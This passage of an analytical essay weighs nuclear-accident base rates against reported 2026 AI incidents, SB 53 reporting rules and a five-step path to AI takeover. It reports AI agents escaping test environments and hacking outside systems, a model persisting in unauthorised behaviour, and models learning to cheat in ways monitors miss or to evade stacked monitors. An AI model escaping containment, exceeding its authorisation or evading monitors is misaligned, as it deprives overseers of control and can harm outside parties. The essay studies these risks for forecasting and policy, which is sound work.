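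*OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, 2026) reports a similar case at Meta, where a model in development hacked an outside system after an independent testing company made a configuration error. OpenAI's September escape, which Reuters also attributes to a configuration error, happened after Anthropic and Meta had disclosed their own errors. The same kind of mistake therefore recurred at different companies within months. Test data similarly caused false alarms in both the Soviet Union and the United States in the late 1970s, but secrecy could excuse that repetition, whereas the earlier AI errors had been disclosed.

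People who study these escapes disagree about what they imply. Many security experts told Fried and Sabin that basic security controls could have prevented many of them, which would make them look like ordinary malfunctions that engineers can fix. *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) reports a more pessimistic view among AI executives and safety researchers, who doubt that companies can anticipate every route a persistent system might find. Both views could be right, because basic controls would close the obvious ways out and a persistent agent would then try the others.

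Companies find some failures before they release a model. In September OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because, according to Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, it "didn't quite meet the bar". Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, writes that the model had become more persistent at finishing tasks and OpenAI needed to balance this against unauthorised behaviour.

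OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes new kinds of failure that existing tests had missed. They appeared after OpenAI's staff began limited use of an earlier model trained for long tasks. OpenAI suspended access to the model and used the failures to design new tests.

### What the counts can show

Incident counts range from three to tens of thousands, depending on what people count.

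| Count | What it covers | Out of how many |
|---|---|---|
| Over 1,000 | Entries in the public AI Incident Database as of 2025 | Unknown |
| Tens of thousands | Problematic actions by models that companies and researchers were investigating in September 2026 | Hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, plus real-world use |
| More than 100 | Organisations that OpenAI had told about unauthorised activity by its agents, as of October 2026 | Unknown |
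| 3 | Incidents that Anthropic found in its review | 141,000 test runs |

The AI Incident Database collects cases in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum*, these include self-driving car crashes, biased hiring and leaks of personal data, as well as deliberate disinformation. The database's total therefore mixes misuse with failures that nobody chose, and provides little evidence about misaligned action.

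The tens of thousands of incidents that Mills reports include failed attempts as well as successful ones, and some come from tests in which the company was trying to make a model misbehave. Most are not known to have harmed anyone. It is also unclear how to count them, since the attack on Hugging Face could be one incident or 700.

The failure rate depends heavily on the choice of denominator. Anthropic's figure of three incidents in 141,000 runs is about one in 47,000. But Mills reports that another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5, tried to escape in 1.5% of runs in one set of tests, a rate about 700 times higher. Those tests set tasks that a model could not solve without escaping, and they counted attempts, while the review counted models that had reached outside systems. Even a low rate per run can produce a very large count, since a million test runs at 1.5% would produce 15,000 attempts.

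Most of these figures also come from companies that chose to publish them. Chen told Fried and Sabin that the industry had no common standard for disclosure. A company that searches its records and publishes what it finds will look more dangerous than one that never searches. OpenAI began a broad review after the Hugging Face attack, which led it to tell more than 100 organisations about its agents. A rising count may therefore partly reflect better searching.

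OpenAI now lets any employee flag a suspected incident. It aims to publish simple cases within six business days and cases that need a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases take longer. The policy favours disclosure even when it is unclear whether an incident matters, so published cases can include near-misses. OpenAI adopted the policy voluntarily and can change it.

### What the law requires companies to report

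California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report four kinds of "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) lists the first three below, and the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) quotes the fourth.

- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), changes them or takes them without permission, and this results in death or injury.
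- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to make it do so, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is one that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Developers have 15 days from discovering an incident to report it, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law firm Goodwin (2025) explains that the report must give the incident's date, a short description of it, the reasons it qualifies and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model.

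A near-miss can count only under the fourth category, since the other three require harm. Nobody was injured at Hugging Face. Mission Local reports that Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold". LawAI thinks the attack possibly met parts of the fourth definition but finds it much less clear that it met every part. The attack happened during a test, but OpenAI designed that test to measure hacking, which is not obviously the same as inviting the models to deceive OpenAI.

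The American nuclear regulator, by contrast, records precursors to accidents whether or not they caused damage. If California's rule had applied to reactors, the stuck valve at Davis-Besse would probably have gone unreported.

The law also covers few companies, because it applies only to developers that train a model with more than a set amount of computing power. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to qualify in late January 2026. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. These might reveal some near-misses, but the California Legislature made them confidential. The Office reports on incidents to lawmakers and the governor, but it must leave out trade secrets and anything that would compromise security.

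Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks the governor should have signed his earlier and broader bill, according to Pho (2026) in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked the state to strengthen it after the attack, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out the law, describes the law's purpose as producing evidence about AI risks for future policy. A rule that mostly applies only after people have died is a poor way to collect evidence about preventing deaths. The report concludes that California still needs to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

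New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and the penalty for a first violation can reach $1 million. The shorter deadline does not by itself add near-misses to the record. According to Singer and colleagues, SB 53 inspired the New York law, so an event that doesn't meet California's definition may well not meet New York's either.

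### Which of these events are precursors?

Whether an event is a precursor depends on the path to disaster. Many researchers worry that misaligned action could lead to disaster by roughly the following path.

1. A system does something that its developer has not authorised.
2. It gets out of the environment meant to contain it.
3. The developer fails to notice or stop it in time.
4. It gains so much access, or makes so many copies of itself, that nobody can shut it down.
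5. It causes harm on a catastrophic scale.

The attack on Hugging Face went through the first two steps and, as far as OpenAI's monitoring was concerned, the third. The September escape went through the first two, and reviewers stopped it at the third. GPT-6.1 Astra showed a tendency towards the first step, and OpenAI held the model back. Biased hiring software can do harm but isn't on this path. Someone more worried about many systems interacting would draw a different path and count different events.

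Nobody has seen the last two steps happen. Engineers could call the stuck valve at Davis-Besse a precursor because they understood how an overheated reactor core melts. For AI, the closest public evidence on copying is another OpenAI study, which 北京商报 describes. In simulations, a malicious instruction spread like a computer worm, with each agent it took over passing it on in its output. OpenAI saw no effect outside its training and tests, and a spreading instruction is still far short of a system that copies itself.

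A sceptic could add that the agents at Hugging Face were only trying to get the answers to a test and had no use for step 4. If so, the attack was a serious security breach but not the start of a catastrophe. The opposing view is that extra access and copies might help an agent finish a harder or longer task. The 2026 escapes are precursors only if the opposing view is right, and more incidents of the same kind would not settle whether it is.

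Anthropic's three incidents give a rough rate for escapes in one setting. If the test runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval is from one incident in 230,000 runs to one in 16,000. The runs probably were not independent, because one badly configured network can let several models escape. Estimating a yearly figure would also require the number of runs all the companies carry out in a year, which is not public.

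A yearly rate of catastrophe is much harder to estimate. If a forecaster treats the six escapes described here (one at Hugging Face, three at Anthropic, one at Meta and one in September) as a year's worth of precursors, Laplace's rule gives 6/8, or 0.75 expected catastrophes a year. As with the nuclear lists, this figure mainly reflects the length of the record, which here is only about a year.

A longer record would help only if the systems stayed much the same. Engineers can learn a good deal about next year's reactors from pumps and valves of an old design, but AI developers replace their models within months. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* adds a related point, that the new complexity emerging at each level of capability makes it hard to argue for a model's safety as rigorously as engineers do in aviation or nuclear power. A failure rate measured on one model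 may therefore be out of date before anyone has enough data to trust it.

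## Does the nuclear accident rate carry over to AI?

A forecaster could apply a number from the nuclear record to AI, such as the estimated 0.9% chance per year that a false alarm starts a war. A more cautious forecaster would borrow only the method, which is to count precursors and multiply by the chance that one becomes a disaster. At a minimum, a forecaster could borrow the general expectation that complex systems sometimes fail in ways nobody foresaw.

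Under the fourth premise, a base rate should come from cases that share the mechanism of the event being forecast. The 0.9% figure hardly meets that condition, since it describes two countries' warning systems and would not apply even to India and Pakistan. The method can carry over to AI if people can describe a path to disaster and recognise its early steps. The expectation can carry over under almost any conditions, but it is of very little use to a forecaster because it fits a disaster every ten years as well as one every 10,000 years.

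### What critics of the comparison reject

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for governing AI from nuclear history, and lists the usual objections to the analogy. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses across the economy. Software is harder to detect than uranium. Private companies lead AI development, whereas states controlled nuclear technology early on. And no event has produced the kind of agreement about AI's dangers that followed Hiroshima.

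Many of these objections are about policies, such as copying the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, and do little to weaken the precursor method. Rohin Shah's objection is more relevant to base rates. In *AI Alignment Open Thread August 2019* (2019), he called the weapons comparison misleading for misalignment and suggested accidents like Chernobyl instead. Another contributor replied that accidents with weapons happen too. Shah's objection therefore favors reactors over weapons as a reference class, but nuclear accidents in general remain a candidate.

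Hatz's main finding is that the analogy is useful in several ways that don't require the two technologies to be very similar. Concepts from nuclear strategy, such as deterrence, help people describe how AI rivalries differ from nuclear ones. Failed nuclear policies provide warnings. For example, the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, an early American proposal for international control of atomic energy, because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. An AI agreement that locked in one country's lead might fail for the same reason. Ambitious nuclear proposals also make it easier to discuss ambitious ones for AI.

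None of these uses involves estimating a probability. If AI systems failed a thousand times as often as nuclear ones, an accident rate borrowed from nuclear history would be too low by a factor of a thousand, but a warning from the Baruch Plan would be just as useful. Some of the works Hatz reviews do borrow something like the precursor method. One uses incident reporting in nuclear power and aviation as a model, and recommends that AI developers decide in advance which events they will report.

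### Does normal accident theory fit AI?

People who apply normal accident theory to AI, such as the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas, argue that the general expectation carries over. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside make a related argument about AI developers in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023). They cite Chernobyl, Three Mile Island and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger as disasters that organisations caused, and warn that an AI company could likewise leak a dangerous model by accident, neglect safety research or suppress its staff's concerns.

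Perrow's theory applies only to systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Modern AI models are complex, since even their developers cannot fully explain how they produce their outputs. Whether they are tightly coupled depends on how people use them. Someone who reads a model's draft letters before sending them has time to catch a mistake, but when a thousand agents share a network, one agent's mistake can affect the others within seconds.

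Critics who expect institutions to slow AI down are in effect predicting loose coupling. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept that AI could transform society, but they expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit the pace. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. Those trials can also reveal that an AI-designed drug is dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, compares AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world without escaping human control.

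If Kapoor and colleagues are right, a failure is less likely to escalate when it has to pass through a hospital, a court or a regulator before it does much harm. These slow institutions offer less protection when an agent breaks into another company's servers, because the agent doesn't need their approval. Kapoor and colleagues also want to make drug testing faster, which could remove some of the delay that makes mistakes easier to catch. Besides delay, they rely on resilience, which they call the most neglected defence against AI risks.

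In Perrow's normal accident theory, an accident requires only that parts of a system interact badly, and no part has to work against the operators. Hendrycks and colleagues put AI systems that deceive people or seek power in a separate category, with a cause they call "internal", while they call the cause of organisational failures "accidental". The theory is therefore a reason to expect some unchosen AI failures, but we can learn little from it about the deception and power-seeking that many researchers fear most.

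### Steps that need a person

The nuclear false alarms could have started a war only if somebody had ordered a launch. The fault tree for inadvertent war puts the chance that a president would launch at one in three once an alarm has reached the highest level in a calm period. If the launch were automatic at that point, the risk on that path would triple.

An AI agent with network access may not need anyone's permission to act. When an OpenAI agent escaped in September 2026, human reviewers received the alarm about 18 minutes later. An agent that took one action a second could take more than 1,000 in that time. Agents that can act before a human intervenes have a higher escalation probability, so a rate borrowed from nuclear false alarms would be too low for them.

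Some AI failures cause harm only if a person then acts. A doctor who relies on a false AI report still has to write the prescription, and developers can require a person to approve risky actions. Nuclear accidents don't always need a further human decision to cause harm. The first bomb at Goldsboro could have exploded after it hit the ground, without any further order, if one switch had been in the wrong position.

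### Safeguards that a system can learn to avoid

Suppose three monitors each miss 10% of an AI system's harmful actions, and their errors are independent. A harmful action chosen at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting past all three. A system that tries to evade the monitors without any information about them does no better, and its first attempt will almost certainly set off an alarm. But if it has learned which actions all three miss, it can choose one of those and succeed nearly every time. The danger therefore depends on how much a system can learn about its safeguards before anyone notices that it is trying to evade them.

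AI developers train models with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and behaviour that earns a high score becomes more common. Models sometimes find ways to score well by cheating, so developers may add a monitor that penalises any cheating it detects. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, warn that such penalties can teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor cannot detect.

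Such training could also make a count of precursors misleading. Suppose a model cheats on 1% of its tasks and the monitor detects 90% of the cheating. If the penalties eliminate only the kinds of cheating that the monitor can detect, the model will still cheat on 0.1% of its tasks, but the monitor will detect none of it. NORAD's faulty chip could also go unnoticed, but its errors could not adapt to what the operators would miss.

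A rate borrowed from nuclear accidents would again be too low for AI, though developers may be able to reduce the difference. When monitors detect cheating, Hu and colleagues confine what the model learns from it to a separate set of parameters, which they remove after training. In their experiments, this also prevented cheating that the monitors had missed, but they tested only small models and simple monitors.

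### One fault in many copies

A few states keep thousands of nuclear weapons under guard, and a crash of a plane carrying some of them affects only those weapons. But an AI company can run thousands of copies of one model, all with the same flaws.

Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of an AI model, and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of failing in a given year. If the copies fail independently, the company will average one failure a year, with a 63% chance of at least one in any given year. If a single shared fault makes them all fail together, the average is the same, but all 1,000 copies fail in about one year out of 1,000 and none fail in the other years. Shared faults make precursors rarer and disasters larger, so several quiet years are weaker evidence of safety for AI than for machines that fail independently.

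Training can give a model a shared fault that nobody intended. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show how a trait can spread although the reward ignores it. Each training step makes some answers more likely and others less likely. Let s be the amount of a trait in an answer, and ω the factor by which the step multiplies that answer's probability. If the way of scoring the trait stays the same, the average level of the trait changes by

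Cov(ω, s)

which is the covariance of the two, a measure of how closely they rise and fall together. The trait becomes more common if it tends to appear in the answers that training favours. Suppose 20% of a model's answers flatter the user. If a step multiplies the probability of those answers by 1.2 and of the rest by 0.95, flattery rises to 24%, even if the reward depends only on accuracy. Evolutionary biologists use the same formula, the Price equation, to describe how a trait spreads through a population.

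Soubki and colleagues tested this by training a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic. The questions included a hint from the user, and the share of hints that were right ranged from 10% to 90% across experiments. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. The formula closely matched how the model's tendency to follow wrong hints changed during training.

It is harder to say whether different companies' models will acquire the same faults. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at several organisations, introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. One trait of concern is reward-seeking, in which a model aims for whatever will be scored highly instead of doing the intended task. *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to support the hypothesis that more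 varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. If the hypothesis holds for real models, companies that each train on a wide range of tasks could independently produce the same fault.

Apollo Research and OpenAI found that versions of OpenAI's o3 from later in one training run sided more with their grader than earlier versions did. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the effect in Olmo 3, whose developers published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find it. One failed replication on a different model doesn't refute the original result, but it counts against assuming that all models trained this way share this tendency.

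Identical copies also have an advantage, because a company can simultaneously fix a fault in every copy it runs. Safety improvements reached American nuclear weapons much more slowly. The company loses this advantage if it publishes the model and other people run their own copies. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, notes that models spread cheaply after such a release and that AI safety incidents can now spread worldwide in hours.

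### Margins, standards and the speed of change

Engineers can heat a weapon's parts and measure whether the weak link fails before the strong link. Arms inspectors also rely on physical measurements. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a treaty that banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI has no comparable test for detecting harm before it happens, and that methods for examining a model's internal workings are not yet mature enough to be conclusive.

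Without such tests, a low estimate of the accident rate is harder to justify for AI than for modern weapons, although the lack of tests does not itself make AI more dangerous. The contrast is weaker for the weapons in the accident record, because most of them predate the 1968 safety standard.

AI's rapid change makes any estimate less certain but doesn't clearly raise or lower it. Fujimoto and Benz note that nuclear weapons evolved over decades, whereas AI advances so quickly that counts of past failures soon become obsolete.

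New AI models can also create dangers that no earlier accident could have revealed. A contributor to the *AI Alignment Open Thread August 2019* gives the example of wartime physicists, who had to consider whether the first nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere by creating temperatures nobody had experience with. What people would do with nuclear weapons after a successful test was a completely different question. The accident record helps with questions about how people handle a working technology, but a forecaster needs another source, such as theory, for questions about physical conditions nobody has observed.

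### Small failures as warnings

Frequent change is less of a problem if small AI failures give developers plenty of warning. Shah expected less severe failures to occur before any that threatened humanity's survival, and for the same underlying reasons, so developers would notice, understand and fix them. On this view, AI's many small failures lower the risk of a large one by giving developers chances to learn, and nuclear forces had fewer such chances.

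Shah thought critics would doubt that developers would fix the cause of a problem rather than just cover it up. Another contributor worried that a sudden jump in capability could create new kinds of problems without smaller versions appearing first.

The same discussion gives a possible example of such a jump, in which an AI system breaks into a computing centre, copies itself there and uses the extra computing power to break into the next one. Hardly any system would try this while success is unlikely, because people would probably catch it early. Once success becomes likely, the first serious attempt could be the disaster. One reply was that slightly weaker systems would already have exploited the easy targets, and another was that some systems might be reckless enough to try before success was likely.

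How much warning people get therefore depends on how cautious the systems are. If a system judges its chances accurately and tries whenever it has a 1% chance of success, it will fail 99 times for each success on average, but if it waits for a 90% chance, it will fail once for every nine successes. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were after test answers, so they are weak evidence of how cautious a system planning to take over computing centres would be.

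Warnings also have to lead to safer behaviour, and the repeated configuration errors of 2026 suggest they don't always. Even if safety improves, the total risk may not fall. Hatz describes a model of technology races in which investing in safety can increase the danger, because it encourages developers to deploy immature systems sooner. Makrehchi proposes watching whether audits, safety testing and incident reporting reliably reduce harm, or whether harm grows faster than oversight. Shah's optimism would be justified only in the first case.

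### How bad a typical failure is

Most AI failures do far less damage than a nuclear explosion, so a forecaster who counts all of them should use a lower escalation probability. A self-driving car that hits a lamp post, for example, is very unlikely to lead to a catastrophe. But nuclear false alarms usually did no direct damage either, so low average severity is a reason to count AI failures selectively rather than dismiss them all.

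A forecaster who counts every failure has to estimate how quickly severe ones become rarer. Suppose that, among incidents that kill at least one person, the chance of killing at least x people is x^(−a). For 8 billion deaths, this gives

a = 1: about 1 in 8 billion

a = 0.5: about 1 in 89,000

The two answers differ by a factor of about 90,000. Data on small incidents could help estimate a, but they cannot show that the same curve continues up to billions of deaths.

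*AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, a 2023 collection of reference classes by the researcher Zach Freitas-Groff, includes a calculation of this kind. For one class, it combines the frequency of critical AI incidents with the chance that such an incident would kill everyone, using several possible distributions. The highest result was about 0.1% over 50 years. Freitas-Groff called this reference class a tenuous and poor fit.

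### A worked example

The differences affect the two inputs of the precursor method in different ways.

| Difference from nuclear accidents | Number of precursors | Escalation probability |
|---|---|---|
| No human order needed | Little change | Higher |
| System can work against its safeguards | Count may be too low | Higher |
| Many copies share a fault | Fewer separate events | Higher |
| No physical margins or numerical standard | Little change | Less certain |
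| Systems change within months | Less certain | Less certain |
| Many small failures to learn from | Lower, if developers fix the causes | Lower, if large failures have the same causes |
| Most failures do little harm | Depends on what people count | Lower in a broad count |

The next table, whose inputs are all invented, shows how much such changes could matter. The starting case assumes ten serious AI precursors a year, such as escapes that go unnoticed for a day, and a one-in-10,000 chance that each becomes a catastrophe. With r precursors a year and an escalation probability p, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is 1 − e^(−rp).

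| Precursors a year | p = 1 in 100,000 | p = 1 in 10,000 | p = 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% |

Changing one input by a factor of ten changes the yearly risk by about the same factor. Raising both tenfold increases the risk from 0.1% to 9.5%, while lowering both tenfold reduces it to 0.001%. The inputs could well move together, since a more capable model might escape more often and also do more with each escape. Over ten years, the chance of catastrophe is 1% in the starting case and 63% in the worst case.

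The calm-period calculation for nuclear false alarms implies that roughly one serious alarm in 200 would lead to a launch. If ten AI precursors occurred each year and each had the same chance of escalating, the yearly risk would be about 5%, fifty times the starting case. But that estimate would depend on assumptions about officers and presidents, who have no part in an AI escape.

A few years of good reporting could show which row of the table (the number of precursors a year) is closest to the truth, but not which column (the probability that a precursor escalates to a catastrophe). Even after 100 precursors without a catastrophe, the 95% upper limit on the escalation probability would be about 3%. Lowering that limit to one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 precursors without a catastrophe, or 3,000 years at ten a year. People who agree on the number of incidents can therefore still disagree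 about the risk by a factor of 100 or more.

### Weighting several reference classes

A forecaster who finds no single reference class convincing can combine several. Freitas-Groff did this to estimate the chance that AI with superhuman general abilities would cause human extinction within 50 years. He started by weighting all the estimates equally, then gave less weight to those that largely duplicated one another and sometimes gave more to a class that seemed especially relevant.

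The reference class given the most weight was what happens to other species when a much more intelligent one appears, as when many large animals died out after humans arrived. The class given the next most weight was other proposed causes of human extinction, such as asteroids. Nuclear accidents were not a separate class.

| Reference class | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| Newly intelligent or invasive species | 6.7% | 0.52% |
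| Previous threatening inventions | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| Serious product defects | 2.3% | 0.065% |
| AI incidents so far | 0.07% | 0.14% |
| Other extinction threats | 0.005% | 0.0004% |
| All classes, weighted | 3.75% | 0.03% |

These figures are rough, as Freitas-Groff warned. The geometric mean for AI incidents must contain an error, because it is higher than the highest estimate in that class, which is impossible for an average. The figure for earlier inventions depends heavily on the choice of prior, since no invention has yet caused human extinction.

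The choice of average changes the result by a factor of more than 100. An arithmetic mean adds the estimates, so it depends mostly on the highest ones. A geometric mean multiplies them and takes a root, so very low estimates can pull it down sharply. For two classes that give 10% and 0.001%, the arithmetic mean is 5% and the geometric mean is 0.1%. The arithmetic mean is right if the weights are the probabilities that each class is the correct model, because the total probability is then the weighted sum.

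The weights matter less in this case. Giving all five classes equal weight would produce an arithmetic mean of 2.6%, and leaving out the species class would reduce it to 1.6%. Switching to a geometric mean has a much larger effect than either change.

Critics call this exercise reference-class tennis, in which each side answers an inconvenient class with one it prefers. Freitas-Groff replied that some classes are more plausible than others, and that a list at least shows which ones a person must rely on to reach a high or low estimate. In this list, the people with the most reason to worry are those who expect AI to affect humans the way humans have affected other animals.

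Before adding nuclear accidents to such a list, a forecaster would have to convert them to the same outcome, since an accidental bomb explosion is not human extinction. False alarms, weapon accidents and reactor meltdowns also provide overlapping evidence about complex systems. With equal weighting, the nuclear record would make up half the total if the forecaster counted these as three classes alongside three others, but a quarter if they counted as one.

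Makrehchi uses different historical comparisons for different questions rather than averaging them. Nuclear technology is the comparison for irreversible, worldwide risks, the Industrial Revolution for changes in work, and earlier computing for how technology spreads. This keeps the reassuring history of personal computers from lowering an estimate of catastrophic risk. But a forecaster who uses only the nuclear record must still decide how much weight to give false alarms, damaged bombs and melted reactors.
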